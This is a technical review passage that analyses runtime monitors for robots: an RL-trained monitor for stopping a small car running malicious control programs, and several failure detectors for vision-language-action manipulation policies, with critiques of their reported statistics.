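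### The online monitor

At every step of the control loop, the monitor receives the current sensor readings, commands and controller error. A neural network with layers of 150, 75 and 25 units estimates the Q-values of CONTINUE and STOP. Even if the network received all 1,080 distances from a laser sweep, it would have only about 175,000 weights, so a car's onboard computer should easily run it at every step.

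STOP resets the controller to its last known good state, which RoboCop keeps in a history buffer. Kaur and colleagues do not explain how the monitor decides whether an earlier state was good. This could be a serious problem in a slow attack, because a sensor that has drifted for a minute before the alarm may also have corrupted the most recent stored states. A reset would also achieve little if it restored the controller's settings but left the malicious program in place. In the example from the physical trial, the car simply halted.

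During training, a correct judgement at time t earns

$$r_t = R\left(1-\beta\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

and a wrong one earns 0. R is the largest possible reward, T is the length of time over which the reward shrinks, and β sets how much it shrinks. Kaur and colleagues intend the shrinking reward to make the monitor decide quickly.

The paper does not give values for R, β or T. As an illustration, the table uses R = 1 and β = 0.5, with T set to either 48 seconds (one lap in the simulator) or 240 seconds (the real car's hallway run). It shows the reward for a correct STOP at 7 seconds, when RoboCop halted the car in the paper's main example, and at 17 seconds, when the same car crashed without RoboCop.

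| Time of the correct STOP | Reward, T = 48 s | Reward, T = 240 s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 0.93 | 0.985 |
| 17 seconds | 0.82 | 0.965 |

Stopping ten seconds earlier saved the car but adds only 0.10 points in one case and 0.02 in the other. The formula has no term for a crash, so a STOP at the moment of impact would score nearly as high as one early enough to prevent it.

The monitor learns its Q-values by double Q-learning, a variant that corrects a common bias. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose both actions are really worth 10, but the current estimates are 11 and 9. Ordinary Q-learning would use 11. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates, Q, and takes its value from another, Q′:

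$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,Q'\!\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

If the errors in Q′ are independent of those in Q, the Q′ value of the chosen action will average 10. The algorithm printed in the paper adds each target to the old Q-value without subtracting anything, which is probably shorthand for the usual update. If a program followed it literally, the values would grow without limit.

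The monitor trained for 200 rounds of 100 episodes each in the F1TENTH simulator, on a track called Porto. If each episode lasted one lap, that comes to about 267 hours of simulated driving. The paper does not report the discount factor γ or the share of episodes that contained an attack.

### What the reward encourages

A false alarm and a missed attack both earn 0 rather than a negative reward. How strongly the reward discourages these errors depends on whether STOP ends the training episode, which Kaur and colleagues do not specify.

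If STOP ends the episode, a false alarm forfeits a large future reward. Suppose R is 1, γ is 0.99 and the time factor, which is close to 1 early in a run, is left out. During a normal run, each correct CONTINUE earns one point, and the discounted total for continuing is 100 points. During an attack, a correct STOP earns one point. If the probability of an attack is p and further readings would add no information, the expected return is p for stopping and 100(1 − p) for continuing. The monitor should stop only when p is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent, and it should wait for even greater certainty if the next readings might be informative. Such a monitor would rarely stop a car that was running normally, but it might also let an attack continue while it waited for more evidence.

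The discount factor would also create much more time pressure than β. At 40 decisions a second, ten seconds of delay is 400 steps, and a γ of 0.99 would reduce a reward delayed that long to less than 2 per cent of its original value.

The reset suggests that the episode may continue after STOP. If it does, the monitor loses only one step's reward for a false alarm. If its answer also has no effect on later readings, the task is classification, as it is for Wu and Ortiz's detector, and the best rule is to stop whenever p is above 50 per cent. The time factor scales the reward for both answers equally, so reducing the reward for later answers would not make this monitor decide sooner.

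The mix of training episodes also matters in that case. About 52 per cent of the programs in the dataset behind RoboCop are malicious. If the training episodes had the same mix, and the malicious ones counted as malicious from their first step, the monitor's best first action would be STOP, even though the car had not yet done anything unusual.

When STOP actually resets the controller, it changes what follows, and the threshold could rise or fall. But the reward still does not account for the disruption to an operator when the car halts halfway down a corridor. The drone monitor by Lazarus and colleagues had an explicit penalty for opening the parachute, which the designers could raise or lower, but RoboCop's formula has no equivalent setting.

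### The RoboMal programs

The main source of test material was RoboMal, a public dataset of control programs for the same small car. *RoboMal* (Kaur, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes 450 files, 232 malicious and 218 good. The RoboCop paper gives the total as 452. The RoboCop researchers also generated files that replicate attacks, but do not state how many or how these affected the balance between malicious and good files.

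The RoboMal researchers made each malicious file by changing the controller's gains, scaling factors or structure until the simulated car's performance "degraded drastically". The car might crash into the wall, fail to move or drive the wrong way. They made the good files by changing the same sort of parameters while keeping the car's performance within acceptable bounds, so some good files only make the car slower. Each file is about 18 megabytes, but the part that controls the car takes up only 1,000 to 1,300 bytes.

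"Malicious" here means that the car drove badly in a simulator. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy because a poor programmer can produce the same behaviour by accident, so they used samples from several programmers. The programmer's intention may not matter for a monitor that only has to stop a dangerous car, but the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector distinguishes an attack from an honest mistake.

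RoboMal also came with its own detector, an LSTM that read the code and reached 85 per cent accuracy. Its published false-positive rate of 13 per cent is the number of false alarms divided by all alarms, not by all good files. The two calculations give similar results in this dataset because it contains nearly equal numbers of good and malicious files, but the results would differ greatly if malicious files were rare.

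### Results on the control programs

Kaur and colleagues tested RoboCop by cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the system on each part after training it on the other nine. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious programs that the system misses. The last column below is recalculated from the printed accuracy and precision, assuming 232 malicious and 218 good files.

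| System | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | False-negative rate, printed | False-negative rate, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMal detector | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RoboCop, software check only | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| RoboCop, check and monitor | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the printed figures, adding the monitor cut missed attacks from 24 per cent to 2 per cent. Those two numbers do not fit the rest of the table. A false-negative rate of 0.02 means a recall of 0.98, and with a precision of 0.95 that gives

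$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.98}{0.95 + 0.98} = 0.965$$

instead of the printed 0.93. This calculation does not depend on how many files were malicious. The software check has the opposite problem. A recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.89 give an F1 of 0.82, below the printed 0.87.

Rounding could move the recalculated rates by about two percentage points, which is too little to explain the differences. An unusual mix of files does not explain them either, because the printed accuracy, precision and false-negative rate would require about 39 per cent of the files to be malicious in the row for the software check and about 84 per cent in the row for the full system. If accuracy and precision are correct, the monitor roughly halved the share of missed attacks, from 15 to 7 per cent, which is a useful improvement but much smaller than a twelvefold reduction.

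Kaur and colleagues do not report how often the full system flagged good programs. With the RoboMal class sizes, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98 imply about 12 false alarms among the 218 good files, or 5.5 per cent. If the accuracy of 0.94 is correct instead of the precision, there were about 22, or 10 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably between 5 and 10 per cent. It cannot be converted into false alarms per hour of driving, and the high precision depends on malicious programs making up about half of the test.

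#### Attacks left out of training

In a second test, Kaur and colleagues removed one class of attack from the training data and used it only for testing. They then repeated this for the other classes.

| Class left out | Software check only | Check and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor attacks | 85% | 93% |
| Controller attacks | 91% | 92% |
| Velocity attacks | 89% | 97% |
| Steering attacks | 83% | 93% |

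The monitor added 8 to 10 percentage points for three of the classes but only one point for controller attacks. The claim of 93 per cent accuracy on zero-day attacks comes from these figures. They show that RoboCop can recognise a class of attack that was missing from the training files. But the left-out attacks came from the same dataset, car and driving task as the others, so an attack from a different source could be harder to recognise. It is also unclear whether Kaur and colleagues removed the left-out class from the monitor's own training in the simulator.

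It is also unclear whether the test sets in this experiment contained any good programs. If they contained only the left-out attacks, accuracy equals recall, and a system that labelled every program malicious would score 100 per cent.

This happened in *ROBOGUARDZ*, a related paper by the same team, in which Kaur, Celik and Voyles describe a software check without a monitor and test it on the same 450 files. They divide the malicious files into 24 attacks on parameters, 29 on the steering servo, 60 on velocity, 81 on steering and 38 on safety functions. Their zero-shot test, which measures performance on a class left out of training, includes only malicious files from that class. The reported accuracy of 94.25 per cent and false-negative rate of 5.8 per cent therefore express the same result. The paper also reports a precision of 94.25 per cent, but precision must be 100 per cent because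 the test has no good files that could cause false alarms.

A broader RoboGuardZ test also included familiar classes. The reported precision is 92.39 per cent, the recall 95.62 per cent and the F1 96.58 per cent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, and averaging over several runs can't raise it above both.

RoboGuardZ, however, achieves about the same average score on left-out classes as the full RoboCop system, and does so before the car moves. The comparison is loose because the two papers divide the attacks into different classes, but it suggests that a better software check might provide much of the improvement credited to the online monitor in the RoboCop table.

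#### The missing runtime comparison

The monitor also had an advantage over the software-only systems in the table, which had to infer the car's behaviour from the code. The RoboMal researchers labelled a program malicious if the car crashed, stood still or went the wrong way in a simulator, and a monitor that observes the car running the program receives evidence of that behaviour.

A fair test of reinforcement learning would compare RoboCop with other ways of monitoring the car. These could include a hand-written rule that stops the car if it has not moved for two seconds, is pointing the wrong way or is about to hit a wall, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same states and labels. Kaur and colleagues compare RoboCop with three earlier systems in a checklist of the attacks each can detect, but did not run those systems on the car. The results are therefore stronger evidence for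 adding some form of runtime monitoring than for training it by reinforcement learning.

### Twenty attacks in simulation and on the car

The most direct test of the monitor used 20 new attacks that the software check had missed. Kaur and colleagues ran the test in simulation and on the physical car, but do not report the results separately. RoboCop stopped the car within 25 per cent of the total running time in 18 cases. In one case it took 30 per cent, and in the remaining case the car crashed.

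The 25 per cent limit is about 12 seconds in simulation, where a lap takes about 48 seconds, but a minute in the hallway, where a run takes four minutes. In the paper's example, the car without RoboCop crashed after 17 seconds. A stop at 60 seconds would have met the limit but come 43 seconds after the crash.

The number of crashes is therefore more informative than the stopping times. Nineteen of the 20 runs ended without a crash. If the attacks were a random sample of those the car might face, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash-free rate would run from about 75 to 99.9 per cent. But the researchers designed the attacks, so the crash-free rate against other people's attacks may be lower than even this wide interval suggests.

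It is also unclear how many of the 20 attacks would have caused a crash without the monitor, because the paper describes only one unprotected run, the one that ended after 17 seconds. Some of the malicious programs in RoboMal only make the car stand still, and such an attack would count as crash-free with or without RoboCop. Running all 20 attacks with the monitor switched off would have given a baseline.

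The 7-second figure comes from the same example. The abstract gives it as the time within which RoboCop identifies attacks on the robot, but the paper contains no average or list of detection delays. At 40 decisions a second, 7 seconds is 280 decisions. Detection within 7 seconds was fast enough in the example, but it could be too slow to stop an attack that steers the car into a wall within a second.

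#### No trial without an attack

The largest gap in the trial is that Kaur and colleagues do not report any attack-free runs, so the results cannot rule out that RoboCop stops healthy cars too often. A timer that always halted the car after five seconds would have made it useless, but would also have stopped all 20 attacks within the 25 per cent limit, provided that none of them caused a crash sooner.

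False alarms have to be extremely rare for the car to finish its task. The monitor makes 40 decisions a second, or 9,600 in a four-minute run. If it raised a false alarm on one decision in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would stop about 62 per cent of healthy cars before the end of the hallway. To let 90 per cent of them finish, it could raise no more than about one false alarm in 91,000 decisions. Correlated errors would relax this requirement somewhat.

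Twenty attack-free runs would take only 80 minutes. If RoboCop stopped none of them, the experimenters could be 95 per cent confident that it stops fewer than about 14 per cent of attack-free runs. That limit is loose, but it would rule out a monitor that behaves like the timer. The runs should include harmless surprises, such as a slippery floor or a person walking past, because an empty hallway may produce fewer false alarms than ordinary use.

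The 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that an overly cautious monitor can cause frequent false stops. It recommends reporting five measures together: the gain in safety, the success rate on tasks without attacks, the delay, the frequency of interventions and the rate of successful recovery. RoboCop's results cover the gain in safety only partly, because most of the unprotected runs are missing, and the delay only through one example and the broad time limits. The RoboCop paper has no figures for the other three measures, even though recovery is the purpose of resetting the controller.

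#### The cost of running it

Kaur and colleagues report that the online monitor added 12 per cent to the computation during driving and that the framework took up about 20 megabytes. They do not specify whether the 12 per cent refers to processor time, memory or the length of each control step. If the monitor shares a processor with the controller, the longest delay it can cause matters more than the average, because a single late steering command can be dangerous. The monitor runs on the robot's own computer, so it also needs protection from the attacker.

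RoboGuardZ reports that its software check took 20 milliseconds on a Jetson TX2 computer and 175 milliseconds on a cheaper Raspberry Pi. Kaur and colleagues propose running the check either once at the start or before every operation cycle. Running it once seems practical on either computer. If an operation cycle meant a single 25-millisecond sweep of the laser scanner, running it before every cycle would be far too slow on the Raspberry Pi and would leave the Jetson only 5 milliseconds per cycle for everything else.

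### The claim about short and long horizons

Kaur and colleagues write that the monitor detects malicious intent "across short and long horizons", but they do not define either horizon. The phrase could refer to the evidence window, the look-ahead horizon or the speed at which an attack develops, and the evidence for the claim differs with each meaning.

The evidence window appears to be a single step. The state contains the current readings, commands and errors, and the network has no memory of earlier states. The paper describes the history buffer of past states as a source for resets, not as an input to the network. The wall-following controller in the RoboMal dataset responds only to the present error and its rate of change, so it lacks an accumulated error, like the integral term in a PID controller, that could act as a simple memory.

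A monitor with this design can still catch some slow attacks. If false data gradually make the left wall seem farther away, the distances to the two sides may eventually stop adding up to the width of the hallway, and a single sweep would show the mismatch. The monitor would have much more trouble detecting a small bias hidden by the noise in each sweep.

The look-ahead horizon may well be long. Kaur and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits the task because it accounts for long-term consequences, so they probably mean this kind of horizon. But nobody can calculate the horizon's length without the discount factor. And if STOP neither ended the training episode nor changed what followed, looking ahead would make no difference to the best decision.

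The remaining sense matters most to a user, and the experiments barely test it. The RoboMal researchers chose changes that made the car drive much worse. Kaur and colleagues plot one or two examples of each kind of attack, over periods of 0.8 to 8 seconds. No results separate fast attacks from slow ones. The later stops in the trial of 20 attacks may have involved slow attacks, or the monitor may have been late in recognising fast ones.

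A fairly small experiment could settle the question. The researchers could increase a sensor's bias to the same final value over 1, 10 and 60 seconds, and report recall and detection delay for each. They could then repeat the test with a monitor that also receives an average of the last few hundred readings. If the two monitors did equally well on the 60-second attacks at the same rate of false alarms, the current readings would be enough for this car.

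### Replication and related trials

RoboCop appears to have no published replication, by its designers or by an independent group, and no direct successor. Kaur and colleagues planned to extend it to other robots and controllers using physics-based methods. The bibliography page *Upinder Kaur* lists the lead researcher's later work on a robot gripper and on a sensor that measures methane from cattle.

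*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a different kind of monitor on the same model of car, an F1TENTH, simulated in a square hallway with four right-angle turns. The car steers using 21 laser distances and drives until it crashes or reaches 200 steps. The researchers collected 407 samples under ordinary conditions by varying the car's starting position and heading. They then created four sensor faults by removing three or five of the laser distances or adding one of two levels of random noise. The study does not replicate the RoboCop trial, because its method is different and its faults are not attacks, but a similar range of ordinary starting positions would be a good basis for the attack-free test that RoboCop lacks.

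A more closely related 2024 study, *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, trained an agent to respond to attacks on a larger ground vehicle. Attacks arrive at intervals while the vehicle follows a route. The agent can change the state of components such as the generator and the high-voltage system, and switching off either one stops the vehicle. The researchers also tried the trained model on a physical vehicle. The agent responds to reported component states instead of detecting attacks in raw sensor data, so its results would not confirm RoboCop's. But its goal is more complete, because the mission succeeds only if the vehicle reaches its destination before a time limit. Training a monitor towards that goal would discourage unnecessary stops.

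## Sudden and slow failures of learned manipulation policies

Some of the most direct comparisons of fast and slow detection use robot arms that pick up, stack and pour things. A neural network called the policy turns camera images into arm movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate recordings of people performing the task by remote control. A vision-language-action model is a large policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the knife in the bowl", and can attempt many tasks.

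The failures in these experiments are accidents, not attacks. The gripper may miss a cup, knock it over or hover above it until time runs out. Only one of the monitors below uses a reinforcement-learning method, but the studies are still useful here because most include hundreds of labelled runs and several record how early the alarm came.

### Learning to predict success

Suppose that at every step a monitor outputs V, the probability that the current run will succeed. People label only whole runs, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. The simplest way to train the monitor is to move every prediction in a run towards y. In a failed run, this uses every step as an example of failure, even those where the arm was moving correctly.

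Temporal-difference learning, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, uses y only for the last prediction. It moves each earlier prediction towards the one that follows it. This works because correct predictions have no predictable drift. If a run has a 60 per cent chance of success now, the next image may raise that to 80 per cent or lower it to 40, but the possible new values must average 60. With h for everything observed up to step t,

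$$V(h_t) = E\left[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t\right]$$

A prediction that breaks this rule is wrong, and the monitor can correct it before anyone knows how the run ends. The training error for one step is (V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁))². If the learner holds the later prediction fixed, the slope of this error with respect to V(hₜ) is 2(V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁)). A small step down the slope, with the factor of 2 absorbed into the step size α, gives

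$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\left[V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\right]$$

At the final step, y replaces the later prediction. This is the Q-learning update from earlier, without discounting or any reward before the end. It also has no choice of action, because the monitor only evaluates what the policy does.

The table follows an invented three-step run in which the arm reaches for a cup, grips and lifts it, then drops it. All predictions start at 0.5, α is 0.5, and each pass uses the predictions from the previous pass.

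| Pass | Reach | Grip | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The failure moves back one step per pass. If this were the only run, all three predictions would eventually fall to zero, just as they would with whole-run labels. The methods differ when runs share steps. Suppose 20 runs pass through the same ordinary grip and 15 of them succeed. One of the five failures began with an unusual approach from the left. Whole-run labels give that approach a zero chance of success, on the evidence of a single run. Temporal-difference learning moves the prediction for that approach towards the grip's 75 per cent chance of success.

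The higher estimate is sensible if the approach makes no difference once the gripper has closed. But if approaching from the left leaves the cup loose in a way the cameras cannot show, temporal-difference learning hides a useful warning. A network with memory can use both the approach and the grip in its estimate, so it pools fewer runs and is less prone to this mistake.

### Results for temporal-difference training

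Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues applied this update to vision-language-action models in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026). They evaluated the predictions with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A predicted success probability of 0.8 for a run that fails scores 0.64, and a monitor that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. They proved that the policy's Q-value is the prediction with the lowest expected score at each step, so a reinforcement learner that estimates this value is also learning accurate probabilities.

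A second measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The two measures can disagree because a monitor can rank runs well while giving failure probabilities that are far too high, or give well-calibrated probabilities that barely differ between failed and successful runs.

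The experiments covered four policies. Most used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. The data also included 532 recorded runs from a real WidowX arm on eight tasks, and recordings from a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. The researchers repeated every test with 21 random splits of the tasks into training and unseen tasks.

Their main comparison was with SAFE, a detector that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025. SAFE uses the policy's internal activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes when producing an action, and is trained on labels for whole runs. The table shows the recurrent version of SAFE, which has a memory, with its original training and with temporal-difference (TD) training. All figures are for unseen tasks.

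| Policy and test | Brier score, original | Brier score, TD | AUC, original | AUC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

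TD training improved the probabilities in five of the six settings but the ranking in only three. The problem also remains hard on the Franka. Half of the Franka runs failed, so always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The original detector did worse than that, and the TD version did only a little better.

The results depended heavily on the network. For recurrent networks that received only the policy's action probabilities, TD training improved both the AUC and the Brier score in all five settings where the test was possible, with AUC gains ranging from less than half a percentage point to almost 16. For a network without memory, TD training lowered the AUC in all six settings, by roughly 1 to 8 points, although the Brier score usually improved. One possible reason is that TD training adjusts each prediction towards the next one. If a single moment contains too little information to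 judge the run, errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones along with the information about failures.

A TD-trained monitor had the best AUC on unseen tasks in four of the six settings. But the results did not clearly show earlier warnings, the method's most attractive potential benefit. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that TD and ordinary training gave similar Brier scores near the start of a run, and that TD's advantage appeared later.

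Part of that late advantage may come from differences in run length. The researchers compared runs at the same fraction of their length, but a LIBERO run ends as soon as the task succeeds, while a failed one continues to the time limit. If a success takes 20 seconds and the limit is 50, the "90 per cent" point is second 18 for the success and second 45 for the failure. A network with memory could learn that any run still going at second 45 has probably failed. This problem doesn't affect the real-robot recordings, because all runs of a task have the same length. It doesn't affect the AUC figures either, because the researchers used only the part of each run up to the length of the task's shortest run.

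The monitor trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO also did not transfer to the WidowX arm. Its AUC there was 0.54, close to guessing, and its Brier score of 0.413 was far worse than the score from always predicting 0.5.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues turn the probability into an alarm using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the scores of past successful runs so that only a chosen share of similar runs should exceed it. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies the prediction but does not set the trade-off between false alarms and earlier stops, whereas in the drone monitor by Lazarus and colleagues, the reward set that trade-off.

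The learned values can also guide the policy. At each step, the researchers sampled ten possible actions from OpenVLA, simulated the immediate result of each and chose the action with the highest predicted success. The success rate on three unseen tasks rose by about 13 percentage points to 55 per cent. With values from ordinary training, it was 50 per cent. This suggests that the predictions capture some consequences of individual actions. The procedure needs a simulator running alongside the robot.

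### Sentinel's two detectors

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a policy can fail by behaving erratically, which may cause a collision within moments, or by steadily doing something useless, which is less urgent but takes longer to recognise. Their system, Sentinel, uses a separate monitor for each kind of failure. It does not use reinforcement learning, and it needs only successful runs and a description of the task.

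The fast detector, STAC, checks whether the policy keeps changing its plans. The policies in these experiments plan a whole sequence of actions, execute the first few and then plan again, so two successive plans cover some of the same future moments. A healthy policy may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it should not switch repeatedly between the two. Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because these policies choose randomly among reasonable options. STAC therefore samples many plans at each decision and measures the distance D between the two sets over the moments they share. It then adds up the distances:

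$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{plans}_i,\ \text{plans}_{i+1})$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. Suppose D averages 1 per decision in normal operation and the threshold is 25. If the policy becomes erratic after five decisions and D jumps to 4, the total passes 25 at the eleventh decision. A mild jitter that raises D to 1.3 from the start sets off the alarm at the twentieth. The total can therefore catch both a sharp change and a small persistent one. But unlike CUSUM, it never falls, so a healthy run that lasts 26 decisions would also set off the alarm.

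The slow detector is a vision-language model, a general-purpose program that takes images and text as input. It receives a video of the run so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough to detect a stalled arm but too slow to prevent a collision.

Agia and colleagues tested erratic failures in Close Box, a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box whose size may differ from those in training. They also tested a real mobile robot that pushes a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs. The alarm times in the table are measured from the start of the run, not the start of the failure, so they are not detection delays. The Close Box times come from the runs with unfamiliar boxes.

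| Test | Detector | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box (simulated) | STAC | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| Close Box (simulated) | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
| Close Box (simulated) | Both | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
| Push Chair (real) | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Push Chair (real) | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Push Chair (real) | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

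In Close Box, adding the second detector lowered accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent, because it raised the share of failures caught by only one percentage point and more than doubled the false alarms. The two detectors seldom raised false alarms on the same runs, so their combined false-alarm rate was almost the sum of their separate rates.

The benefit appeared when the researchers changed the conditions so that the policy mostly failed to make progress. STAC alone then caught 44 per cent of the failures, while the pair caught 93 per cent with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how often the robot fails. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, half erratic and half slow, the pair would catch about 12 more failures than STAC alone and raise about 66 more false alarms.

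The chair trial agrees with the simulations but is too small to estimate error rates precisely. Detecting all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74 per cent. Calibration was also weak, because the researchers set STAC's threshold from only ten successful runs. Even if they had used the highest of the ten totals, a new successful run would have had about a one in eleven chance of exceeding it. Limiting that chance to 5 per cent requires at least 19 runs.

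Two weaker methods in the same experiments help explain the design. Detectors that compared camera images with those from successful runs raised an alarm on every successful run with an unfamiliar box, because they treated an unusual scene as a failure. GPT-4o flagged every run when given a single image instead of a video. In a single image, a half-closed box looks much the same whether the robot is halfway through the job or stuck.

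### Measuring progress from inside the policy

A vision-language model is a slow and expensive way to notice that a robot is behind schedule. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, instead estimated progress from the activations that the policy already computes. They labelled each moment of a successful recording with the fraction of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fitted a weighted sum of the activations to these labels. The monitor's score is the estimated fraction remaining minus the fraction that should remain at that time:

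$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here ζ̂ is the estimate and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, meaning the robot is well behind.

This monitor uses only the activations from the current step, but the clock lets it detect a failure that develops slowly. The clock can also cause false alarms. If a person harmlessly delays the 20-second task by 5 seconds, the score rises by 0.25.

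The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs of six tasks. Half of the runs failed. The monitor trained on no failures, and its AUC for whole runs was 0.909. SAFE without memory, which also trained on 300 failed runs, reached 0.930. The table shows the share of failures detected by different points in the run when 5 per cent of successful runs caused false alarms. Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates robot progress from video. Here it received extra training on these tasks.

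| Monitor | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, no memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, retrained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

At this false-alarm rate, every monitor had caught fewer than 40 per cent of the failures by the halfway point. The recurrent version of SAFE was the best early detector, while the version without memory caught the most failures overall but caught them late. Some failures probably had not begun by halfway, so these figures do not measure the delay between the first mistake and the alarm. Catching so few failures early still limits how much damage an operator could expect to prevent.

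The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per step, so a designer could run it at every decision. Robometer took 550 milliseconds per step, which is too slow for a 25-millisecond control cycle.

The real-robot results are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested 120 runs on a Franka arm, 20 for each of six tasks, and report an average AUC of 0.78 for judging individual moments, but the figures for the six tasks average 0.72. They include 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which would mean that the monitor usually gave failed moments lower scores than successful ones. If the digits were transposed and the correct figure is 0.62, the average would be 0.78.

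On familiar tasks, logpZO, a competing detector that flags unusual activations, has a reported average score of 0.69, but its six individual scores average 0.76. The Progress Probe's lead over it on these tasks is therefore small or absent. On unseen tasks, the reported averages match the individual scores, and the probe is clearly ahead, at 0.81 to logpZO's 0.69.

### Finding where a failure begins

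A failed run may contain 20 seconds of good work and one bad grip. Labelling the whole run "failed" gives a detector many misleading examples, and labelling every moment by hand takes a lot of work. TD learning spreads the failure signal backward to earlier moments. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more direct solution that still needs only one label per run.

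Their detector gives each moment a failure score s between 0 and 1. Training compares a failed run with a successful one and looks only at the highest score in each:

$$L = \max\left(0,\ m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{successful}}\right)$$

Suppose the margin m is 1, the failed run's scores peak at 0.7 and the successful run's peak at 0.3. The loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6, and training reduces it by raising the failed run's peak and lowering the successful run's. This loss depends only on the peaks, so the rest of the failed run can keep low scores. A second term takes the sharpest rise in the failed run's scores as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

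On unseen LIBERO tasks, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with π₀, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE without memory. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failed and successful runs that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, the detector scored slightly higher than the best competitor, with 0.713 against 0.704. The lead was larger on a real xArm 6 robot, with 0.91 against 0.80 on unseen block tasks and 0.97 against 0.88 on unseen kitchen tasks.

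The labels seem to account for much of the improvement. When Park and colleagues gave every moment its run's label and kept the rest of the method the same, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both policies. Memory also contributed, since replacing the recurrent network with one that judged each short window separately lowered balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.77 with OpenVLA and from 0.89 to 0.74 with π₀.

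These figures are averages over false-alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25 per cent. At the 20 per cent target, one successful run in five could end in an unnecessary stop. Lowering the target delayed the alarms.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to raise alarms before a policy made a mistake. They collected 3,180 runs across 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones, and used Gemini to mark when each failure became apparent. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that reads the policy's activations. It trains only on the part of each failed run before the marked moment, because what happens after a failure reveals little about how to prevent it.

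A failure counted as caught only if the alarm came no later than the marked moment. The score was the average share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Raising an alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20 per cent.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 28.0% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% | 28.7% |
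| New skills | 39.0% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | not tested |

The first three rows come from LIBERO-X, a larger simulated set. Training on the moments before a failure helped most when the robot had to use an unfamiliar skill. On the real robot, both monitors were only slightly better than choosing runs at random. A monitor can therefore be highly accurate over a whole run and still give very little advance warning, and several studies in this field report mainly whole-run accuracy.

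### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

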